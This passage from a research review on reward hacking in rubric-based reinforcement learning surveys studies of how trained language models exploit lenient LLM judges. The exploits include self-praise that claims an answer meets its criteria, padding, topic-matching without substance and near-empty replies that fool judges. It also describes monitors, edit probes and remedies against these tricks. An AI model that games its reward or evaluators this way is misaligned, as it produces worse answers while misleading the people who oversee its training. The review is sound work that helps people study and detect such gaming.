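| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The judge that agrees most with the panel may not be the best one for training. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but gives unearned credit 50% more often. It makes up for this by rarely refusing credit that an answer deserves, but wrongly refusing credit matters less in training than wrongly giving it.

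The percentages also understate the problem of unearned credits, because they are shares of all verdicts, including the many that correctly refused credit. On a separate set of medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model about 30% of the rubric points. If the same share of criteria was met here, GPT-4o-mini gave about 23 correct and 10 unearned credits per 100 criteria. Nearly a third of its credits would then have been wrong before training began, compared with about 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

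*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, also found leniency when it compared a model judge with two human reviewers on 200 verdicts. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts and with the judge on 89.5% and 87.0%. The judge's most common error was to accept something the reviewers rejected. The benchmark's developers consider this preferable to excessive strictness for ranking models, but it is the worse error in a training reward.

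Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They scored each judge out of 100 using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers came from GPT-4 models that had not trained against either judge, so this comparison has the same limitation as HealthBench's check against physicians. A developer who saw only these scores might well choose GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run than GPT-OSS-120B.

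### The exploitation rate

To find out how judges hold up under optimisation pressure, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, in both medicine and science. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject:

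$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

The sum runs over all criteria for all test prompts, and criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects the 8-point and 2-point criteria. The exploitation rate is 10/25, or 40%. If one panel member accepted the 8-point criterion, the rate would drop to 8%. Because credit counts as unearned only when every panel member rejects it, Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. The rate covers only new credit, some of which the model may lose by the next check, so it doesn't measure how much of the total score is unearned.

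| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was unearned. The model had still learned something, since its medical score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and kept nearly all of its gain. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until about the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop early.

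Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models and the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. Each set-up had only one training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between the weak and strong judges is far too large for that.

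### Three kinds of unearned credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described the error in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three types. The answers below are invented replies to someone whose iron tablets upset their stomach.

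| Type of failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Suggests taking the tablets with food and explains that this can reduce absorption | "Try taking the tablets with food." |
| Reading in something unstated | 34.6% | States that iron can turn stools black | "Iron can cause harmless changes in digestion." |
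| Matching only the topic | 29.4% | Advises leaving a gap between iron and antacids | "An antacid may settle your stomach." |

The first answer gives the advice and leaves out the drawback. Most compound failures were like this, with one of two required parts missing. In the rest, the answer gave fewer items than the criterion required. The judge made these errors even though its instructions were to refuse credit if any part was missing, except where a criterion merely listed examples.

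A judge that knows about iron tablets can easily supply the fact missing from the second answer, but a patient taking them may not know it and could be alarmed by black stools. Medical knowledge can therefore make a judge more lenient. This type also includes recommendations that lack a required reason or qualification.

The third answer is the most worrying because it mentions antacids and iron but could lead the person to take them together. In loose matching, the judge sometimes accepts a related concept in place of the right one, but more often it checks only whether the answer is on the right subject. A model can then earn points by naming many subjects without getting any of the details right.

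The mix of the three types barely changed during training, and it was similar in medicine and science and for both judges. But the weak judge produced about seven times as many cases as the strong one, whereas on the untrained model's answers it had given unearned credit only two to four times as often. The two comparisons define errors slightly differently, but one would expect the gap to widen if training exploits a judge's mistakes. The stable mix suggests that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. However, language models did the sorting, and broad categories can hide differences in detail.

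Some of these errors start with how people or models write criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, recommends that each criterion test only one requirement. Splitting the criterion about food and absorption in two would prevent the judge from overlooking half of it. The method also asks the judge for each verdict three times to allow for variation, but this cannot correct a misreading that the judge repeats every time.

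### Does a more elaborate grader help?

Splitting a rubric into smaller questions doesn't necessarily make grading more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a grader. It tested them with five language models on four collections of expert-scored answers, including school essays, biology answers and replies to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale.

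The simplest design, which puts the whole rubric into one request, was the most accurate overall. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.098 with this design and 0.235 when the grader divided the rubric into weighted subcriteria. On the essays, its errors with the two designs were almost equal, at 0.134 and 0.136. Splitting the rubric may not account for the whole difference, because the developers had tuned the subcriteria's weights on synthetic answers that may not have resembled the real ones.

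Grading a list item by item may help weaker models. On the biology answers, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judging each medical criterion separately, instead of all in one request, changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

Longer instructions can even make a grader worse. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording and format can affect the scores a judge gives. When Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite the rubric for harmful requests with more detailed rules, all five graders had errors of at least 0.436, compared with at most 0.146 under the original. They recommend the single-request design as the default. That is reasonable for evaluating fixed answers, but their experiments didn't train a model against the grader. The experiments also don't show which design gives the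 least exploitable credit, because an average error counts scores that are too strict and scores that are too lenient in the same way.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, a judge may have several biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. The first grades the answer against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The second looks for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and the reward is

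$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers track the rubric score separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each they planted four biases in turn, towards particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format.

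The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. It did not learn to exploit the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench before training ended, probably because those features were initially rare in its answers. The researchers date the onset of gaming to the point where the reward has diverged from the rubric score and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The last column shows the step that their best detector picked.

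| Bias and dataset | What the model learned to add | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 75 |
| Words, HealthBench | Closings such as "feel free to ask" | 91 | 86 |
| Words, VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 132 |
| Format, VerInstruct | A rigid three-part structure | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | A note that the answer meets the user's needs | 460 | 454 |
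| Self-praise, VerInstruct | A declaration that the answer meets the requirements | 478 | 482 |

The model took longer to discover a bias when its feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were only a little over half the odds in an unsuccessful one. For the biases that the model found by step 116, the odds were about equal. A friendly closing can become more common as training reinforces the good answers that contain it, but self-praise is initially held back by its association with poor answers. The pattern holds within each dataset, though six runs provide only limited evidence.

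The model discovered the favoured features sooner when the bonus was bigger. On HealthBench, it began gaming the favoured words at step 133 with $\alpha$ = 0.3 and at step 70 with $\alpha$ = 1. The format bias spread slowly at every bonus size, and even when told to, the model could produce the required structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise did the most damage, although it started late. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for words and tone, the model still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. A developer who ended a trial run at step 400 could therefore have missed the most harmful bias.

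The planted bonuses are large, since 0.5 is half the maximum rubric score, and a real judge's biases may be weaker and harder to isolate. The rubric judge is also a model with biases. Two of the researchers checked its scores on a sample from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is about as large as the gap that marks the onset, although errors in individual scores partly cancel when averaged.

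The detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs without seeing the separate rubric scores or knowing which bias is present. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the change was so gradual that any onset from step 301 to step 443 is defensible. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps with the same underlying model. A simpler monitor that examined a few answers at fixed intervals missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained gaming, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

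### Winning with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in reply to every prompt. It matched or beat the leading models on three popular automatic benchmarks without responding to the questions. The text worked by making the judge misread the layout of its evaluation form. AlpacaEval's correction for length helped the text, because it was short.

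In those tests, fixed answers that simply claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Yet a similar claim succeeded in the physics case. One likely reason is that a judge with a checklist has only the empty answer to assess, while a judge on AlpacaEval can compare it with a real one.

Judges have improved since then, but unevenly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies, some of them only punctuation, on judges that decide whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted some of these replies up to 35% of the time, while judges trained to reject them accepted almost none. Such training protects against known tricks. The more recent cases, the empty derivation and the outputs that made training collapse, are harder to guard against because models found them by trial and error. Training against a new judge may lead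 models to a trick that isn't yet known.

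## How gaming is detected

Developers can test for gaming before, during and after training. The early tests need the fewest resources, but only the later ones are run on answers that the trained model writes.

### Editing answers before training

A developer can test what a score rewards, without training a model, by changing answers in known ways and grading them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, scored with the ordinary rubric sum.

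| Edit to the answer | Change in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The paraphrase, which keeps the content the same, moves the score by about one point. Adding a needless test or deleting the key advice moves it no further, although either could harm a patient. Naming an item, by contrast, clearly raises the score. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one name scores 6.4 points higher.

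The test requires 2,100 gradings, covering the original answers and six edited versions of each. That is less than 2% of the number in one of the paper's training runs, so a developer can get a warning before spending most of the money.

Editing answers and rescoring them shows which changes the reward favours, but not how training will affect the answers. In science, naming an item lowered the score by 0.8 points, so this edit did not indicate that training would make the answers less focused. Adding correct but unrequested material did indicate this, raising the science score by 10.8 points. However, the same edit raised the writing score by 18.9 points, and the trained model's writing answers improved.

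The same method can test a single criterion, such as the one about scope and suitability that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added to its rubrics. The training judge marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing this criterion. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised the failure rate to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%, about the same as paraphrasing did. The criterion therefore penalises padding but does almost nothing about missing advice.

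### Five probes for any measure

The edit test implies that an edit that makes an answer worse should not raise its score, and an edit that leaves it equally good should hardly change the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its tests of model judges. Some of its edits should reverse the verdict, while others, such as reformatting or expanding an answer with the same content, should leave the verdict unchanged.

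Five simple edits cover most of the weaknesses of rubric scores, conciseness ratios and citation percentages. The last column shows them applied to examples from earlier sections.

| Probe | What a sound score does | A measure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: submit no text | Gives the lowest score | Excess characters over a minimal answer: 0, the best possible score |
| Padded: add unrequested material | Stays level or falls | Medical rubric sum: rises by 22.7 points |
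| Split: state each fact as several | Stays level | Tokens per evidence point: improves from 38.3 to 19.2 |
| Repeated: state the supported claims twice | Stays level or falls | Citation recall of the 40-claim report: rises from 60% to 75% |
| Truncated: cut the later points | Falls | Tokens per evidence point: improves from 82.5 to 38.3 |

Four of the five edits are easy to interpret because they don't improve the answer. Padding is harder to interpret because correct extra material sometimes helps the reader. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by padding with filler instead.

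A measure that relies on a judge can also fail because the judge misses an edit. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges with pairs in which one answer is a deliberately damaged copy of the other, so nobody has to label the better one. The damage includes missing or shuffled sentences, altered numbers, deleted names and repeated text. A small Qwen model chose the copy padded with repetition in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%), but with so few comparisons the difference is only suggestive.

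Some newer judges also fail to penalise truncated answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, compares the scores for 35 answers that broke off early with those for 365 complete ones. Granite-4.2-30B gave the two groups almost the same correctness scores, 0.936 and 0.935. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the measured hallucination rate was 0.333 higher for truncated answers than for complete ones, but with Granite it was only 0.013 higher. Because the truncated answers had broken off on their own, they may have differed from the complete ones in other ways. Truncating complete answers on purpose would avoid this problem.

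A developer can also test a judge by changing the criterion while keeping the answer the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes reversing the meaning of HealthBench criteria, which should reverse the verdicts. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain such low figures. A judge that gives the same verdict on opposite criteria is probably responding to its overall impression of the answer.

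All these probes test for weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. A developer would not have included a sentence claiming that an answer meets its criteria without knowing about that trick.

### Two judges during training

To catch tricks that nobody anticipated, developers can have a second judge grade the model's answers during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout*, training Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench Hard, and GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded those answers against the same criteria.

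Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Measured by the reference score, the last 360 steps, from 240 to 600, made the answers worse. In a second experiment, on science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The reward on the training prompts was even less informative, since it averaged 98% over the last 200 steps of the medical run. At step 600, the training judge credited 87.7% of the HealthBench criteria that carry positive points, while the reference judge credited 48.7%. In almost all disagreements, the training judge gave credit that the reference judge refused. The reverse happened on only 2.5% of criteria.

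The shape of the curves matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose that the answers have an average quality of $q_t$ at step $t$, and that each judge has a fixed bias:

$$\text{training score} = q_t + a \qquad\qquad \text{reference score} = q_t + b$$

The gap is then $a-b$ at every step, and the two curves rise and fall together. A lenient judge and a strict one would give the answers different scores but agree on whether they are improving. They would still agree if one of them stretched or compressed the scale, as long as better answers get higher scores on average. A fixed bias therefore cannot make one curve rise while the other falls.

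If a reference judge's bias depends on the answers, its scores can fall during training even though quality stays the same. For example, a judge that deducts points for length gives an average score of $q_t + b - kL_t$, where $q_t$ is average quality, $b$ is a constant bias, $k$ is the deduction per character and $L_t$ is the average length, so the score drops if answers get longer but no better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone cannot rule out such a judge, so they also examined the answers. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes a real decline in quality much more likely. In science, however, every late answer reached the length limit, and some of the loss may have come from answers being cut short.

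The test also misses any fault that the rubric doesn't list, because both judges use the same rubric. The exploitation rate has the same limitation, although it does show which criteria the training judge wrongly credits. Both judges' scores can therefore rise together while the answers cover more of the checklist but become less useful.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per input token as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for a check every 20 steps but expensive for checking every training answer.

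Where questions have known answers, an answer key can replace the reference judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward and separately tracked whether its answers were right. The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero and was often negative. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. The problem showed early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%.

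### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. It compares how the model writes on its own with how it writes when it can read the rubric. At each check, they put the rubric into the instructions of the model in training and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the model finds each of these answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference,

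$$\Delta = \frac{1}{3000}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(\ell^{\,\text{without}}_{ij} - \ell^{\,\text{with}}_{ij}\right)$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $j$ to prompt $i$. The gap is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If the average is −0.60 without the rubric and −0.40 with it, the gap is −0.20, which means that a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model is learning to write unprompted what it would write if it had been given the criteria.

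Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the gap for their four main training runs, which covered medicine and science, each with a weak and a strong judge. Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's own scores did not indicate when that peak occurred.

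A likely explanation is that a model that can read the criteria mostly tries to meet them, whereas a model that exploits a judge's mistakes drifts away from answers that do. The panel's grades fit this explanation. In medicine, the panel scored answers written with the rubric in view between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge, far above anything the model achieved without the rubric. The gap was therefore closing towards good answers, not towards a standard that was getting worse. Length does not explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

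To decide when to stop training, the developer keeps the version of the model at which the gap is closest to zero. In medical runs with the weak judge and models of three sizes, this lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training score. The signal was accurate, but the developer would have lost little by ignoring it in these runs. It would be more useful in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, where the later decline was steep, though nobody has reported the gap for that run.

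The calculation requires 3,000 sampled answers per check and access to the model's probabilities, but no outside judge. Its main weakness is that it measures progress towards the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. But judges working without the rubric rated that model's answers worse than the original model's.

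### After training

Criteria that were not part of the reward can reveal what training has made worse, but the result depends on which judge applies them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports coverage and appropriateness (the score on the held-out physician criteria) under two judges: Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different one.

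| | Untrained model | Trained on the rubric sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Doubao-lite | 38.1 | 55.8 |
| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness, Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| Appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Characters per answer | 3,000 | 11,700 |

A developer who reported only Doubao-lite's coverage score would announce a gain of 17.7 points. The related judge detects the loss of appropriateness, but puts it at 8.2 points instead of 28.1. On the physicians' criteria with positive points, it gave credit where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not in 27.5% of cases before training and in 44% to 46% afterwards. This suggests that the model learned to score well with other models in the judge's family as well as with the judge itself, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also grade long answers more strictly.

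Reporting these figures together takes almost no extra work, because the answers and most of the grades already exist. If coverage rises sharply while length quadruples, readers know what to check, though the combination doesn't prove gaming. Raw scores belong in the table too, because readers can't tell from a length-adjusted score alone whether an answer improved or only got shorter.

Absolute scores are hard to compare across judges. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness, 20 points lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. But the two judges ranked eleven models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. An outside judge is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how good any one of them is.

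Rubric-free comparison can detect faults that no criterion mentions, such as advice that gets lost in a long answer. Judges can favour an answer for its position, so they need to grade each pair in both orders. The results should also include the number of ties. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.7% preference for the untrained medical model leaves out 93 of the 300 pairs. It preferred the untrained model in 136 pairs and the trained one in 71.

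Human experts are the most expensive check and the only one that doesn't depend on another model. Unanimous rejections by Mahmoud and colleagues' three-member panel matched experts' "fail" verdicts on individual criteria with a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100, but the answers came from models that had not been trained against a judge. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, only model judges compared or graded the trained models' answers. A few hundred expert verdicts on those answers, covering cases where the judges disagree and a random sample of the rest, would be more informative than many more verdicts on ordinary text.

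### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more model judges does not replace the experts, because judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, about 2.6.

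When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the items are ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so not every answer that differs from the majority label is a clear mistake. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the nine judges and independent ones.

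Stronger judges can be less independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark for judges. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other, so mixing providers didn't help much.

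Adding weaker judges raises a panel's effective number of judges but doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find which mistakes the judges share. That seems a better use of money than adding a fourth or fifth frontier judge.

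These correlations come from ordinary answers, and optimisation can make the problem worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward and hiding the correct answers from it when it judged. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which played no part in training and had to be unanimous, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

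Zhou deliberately kept the model from reasoning step by step, so it produced many wrong answers that could be made convincing. When the model could reason normally, it got 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. The experiment is therefore an extreme case, but open-ended medical or scientific answers also leave much room for plausible mistakes, and there is no hidden answer key to check them against.

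### When the reference becomes a target

A reference judge is no longer a fully independent check once developers use its scores to choose a model version. Even picking the best point in a training run weakens its independence slightly. The 31.2% peak in Yang and colleagues' experiment is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it probably includes some luck. Grading the chosen version on fresh prompts would remove that luck, but only a different judge or a human could detect an error that the reference judge makes consistently.

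Selection alone can cause gaming. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) shows on a coding task that best-of-n selection by a judge's score finds wrong outputs that satisfy the judge. Zhou found that training directly against the three-family reference panel did not stop the gaming and raised a fourth judge's acceptance even more, which is a further reason not to simply use the reference panel as the training judge.

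Held-out tests can become targets unintentionally. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines language models that search for faster programs, using a hidden set of configurations to check whether the programs work in general. Three of the twelve task descriptions disclosed the hidden configurations, and in each case at least one model wrote code specifically for them. Explicit rules against gaming did not help. One description prohibited hard-coding a particular value, so the winning program read the value at runtime and switched to code written for the expected values.

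## What reduces gaming and what it costs

No remedy that researchers have tested stops gaming completely. The better ones recover part of the lost quality or delay the decline, but they lower coverage, need extra model calls or require more work on the rubric. The remedies change different parts of the process, from the scoring rule to the optimiser, so developers can combine them.

### Criteria that must hold together

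*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames much of the damage from rubric training on adding up points, and proposes a scoring rule called ProRubric to limit it. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine, the stages are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which is a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group. The reward is

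$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with it and 0 if not. The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group. A failure clause acts as one more factor, which is 0 when the clause applies.

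This changes what the model gains from learning a single criterion. If the model complies with each criterion independently, with probability $p_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

With grouping, unlike with a plain sum, meeting a criterion more often raises the score more when the model usually meets the others in its group. Suppose a group has two criteria with equal points: deciding correctly how urgently the user needs care, and reminding them to drink water. If the model decides correctly only 5% of the time, learning to include the reminder raises the score a tenth as much as it would under a plain sum. Once the model includes the reminder 80% of the time, improving the decision raises the score 1.6 times as much as under a plain sum. But if the model decides correctly 40% of the time, learning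 the reminder raises the score 80% as much as under a plain sum, so a group this small hardly discourages learning the easy criterion. In a group of eight, if the model meets each of the other seven criteria half the time, improving on the remaining one raises the score only about 6% as much.

The edit test shows similar results. Naming an item without analysing it raises the ProRubric score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3. Adding a needless high-risk test lowers the score by 5.8 points instead of leaving it almost unchanged.

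After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 under the ordinary sum and 54.1 before training. Its coverage was 35.0, higher than in either of those cases. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 instead of 29.5, down from 62.5 before training. In other domains, appropriateness was measured with a separate set of general criteria. Relative to the untrained model, it fell by 3.7 points instead of 11.2 in science, fell by 0.3 instead of 7.1 in dialogue, and rose by 24.3 instead of 16.0 in writing.

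The paper gives two reasons why the medical model still falls short of the untrained one. The first is a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers meet few of the rubric's requirements. The second is that ProRubric still adds up the points for different groups, so extra material still raises the score, and answers grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters. The second reason is more convincing. The copy of the model trained on ready-made answers scored 35.1 on HealthBench, about the same as the ProRubric copy's 34.7, yet its appropriateness was 66.3, so higher coverage doesn't require less appropriate answers. However, it lost 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, while the ProRubric copy gained 2.8.

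The car accident example shows how much the remaining sum matters. ProRubric makes each of that rubric's four parts a group. An essay that never mentions that the situation is urgent loses the emergency group but can still earn the other three, for the same 75% as before. It may also lose the 20 points for communication, because that group requires a closing summary of the key safety message, but it would still get 66%. A short answer that tells the user to go straight to hospital gets 25% at most. If it omits the warning not to eat or drink, it gets nothing, because the emergency group's failure clause also covers that omission.

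In medicine, one overall grade for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, at 36.7. ProRubric's advantage was clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for an overall grade. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained with ProRubric in 33% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the ordinary sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards broad coverage.

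### Changing which criteria count

Yang and colleagues keep the rubric as it is and vary which parts of it count. Their method, Rubric Dropout, borrows from a common technique that randomly switches off units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. It has three steps:

1. For each prompt, drop a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but keep at least three.
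2. Score all 16 answers to the prompt on the remaining criteria.
3. Update the model as usual, and make a new random selection at the next training step.

All the answers to a prompt need the same selection of criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still grades every criterion in a single request, so the method doesn't make judging more expensive.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours. It reduces every answer's lead over the group average by the same factor, which GRPO then largely cancels by rescaling. But it does make some leads less reliable than others. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead is

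$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers are each 10 points ahead, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria that contribute a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition and not as an established explanation. If it is right, dropout should do little against a trick that satisfies many criteria at once, such as the physics answer's claim to meet the whole rubric.

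Duplicate criteria weaken the method. For example, a rubric about a common elbow injury in children has three criteria for the same point, that the injury becomes rare after a certain age. When half the criteria are dropped independently, all three disappear only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, the model still earns credit for the same sentence. Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a whole.

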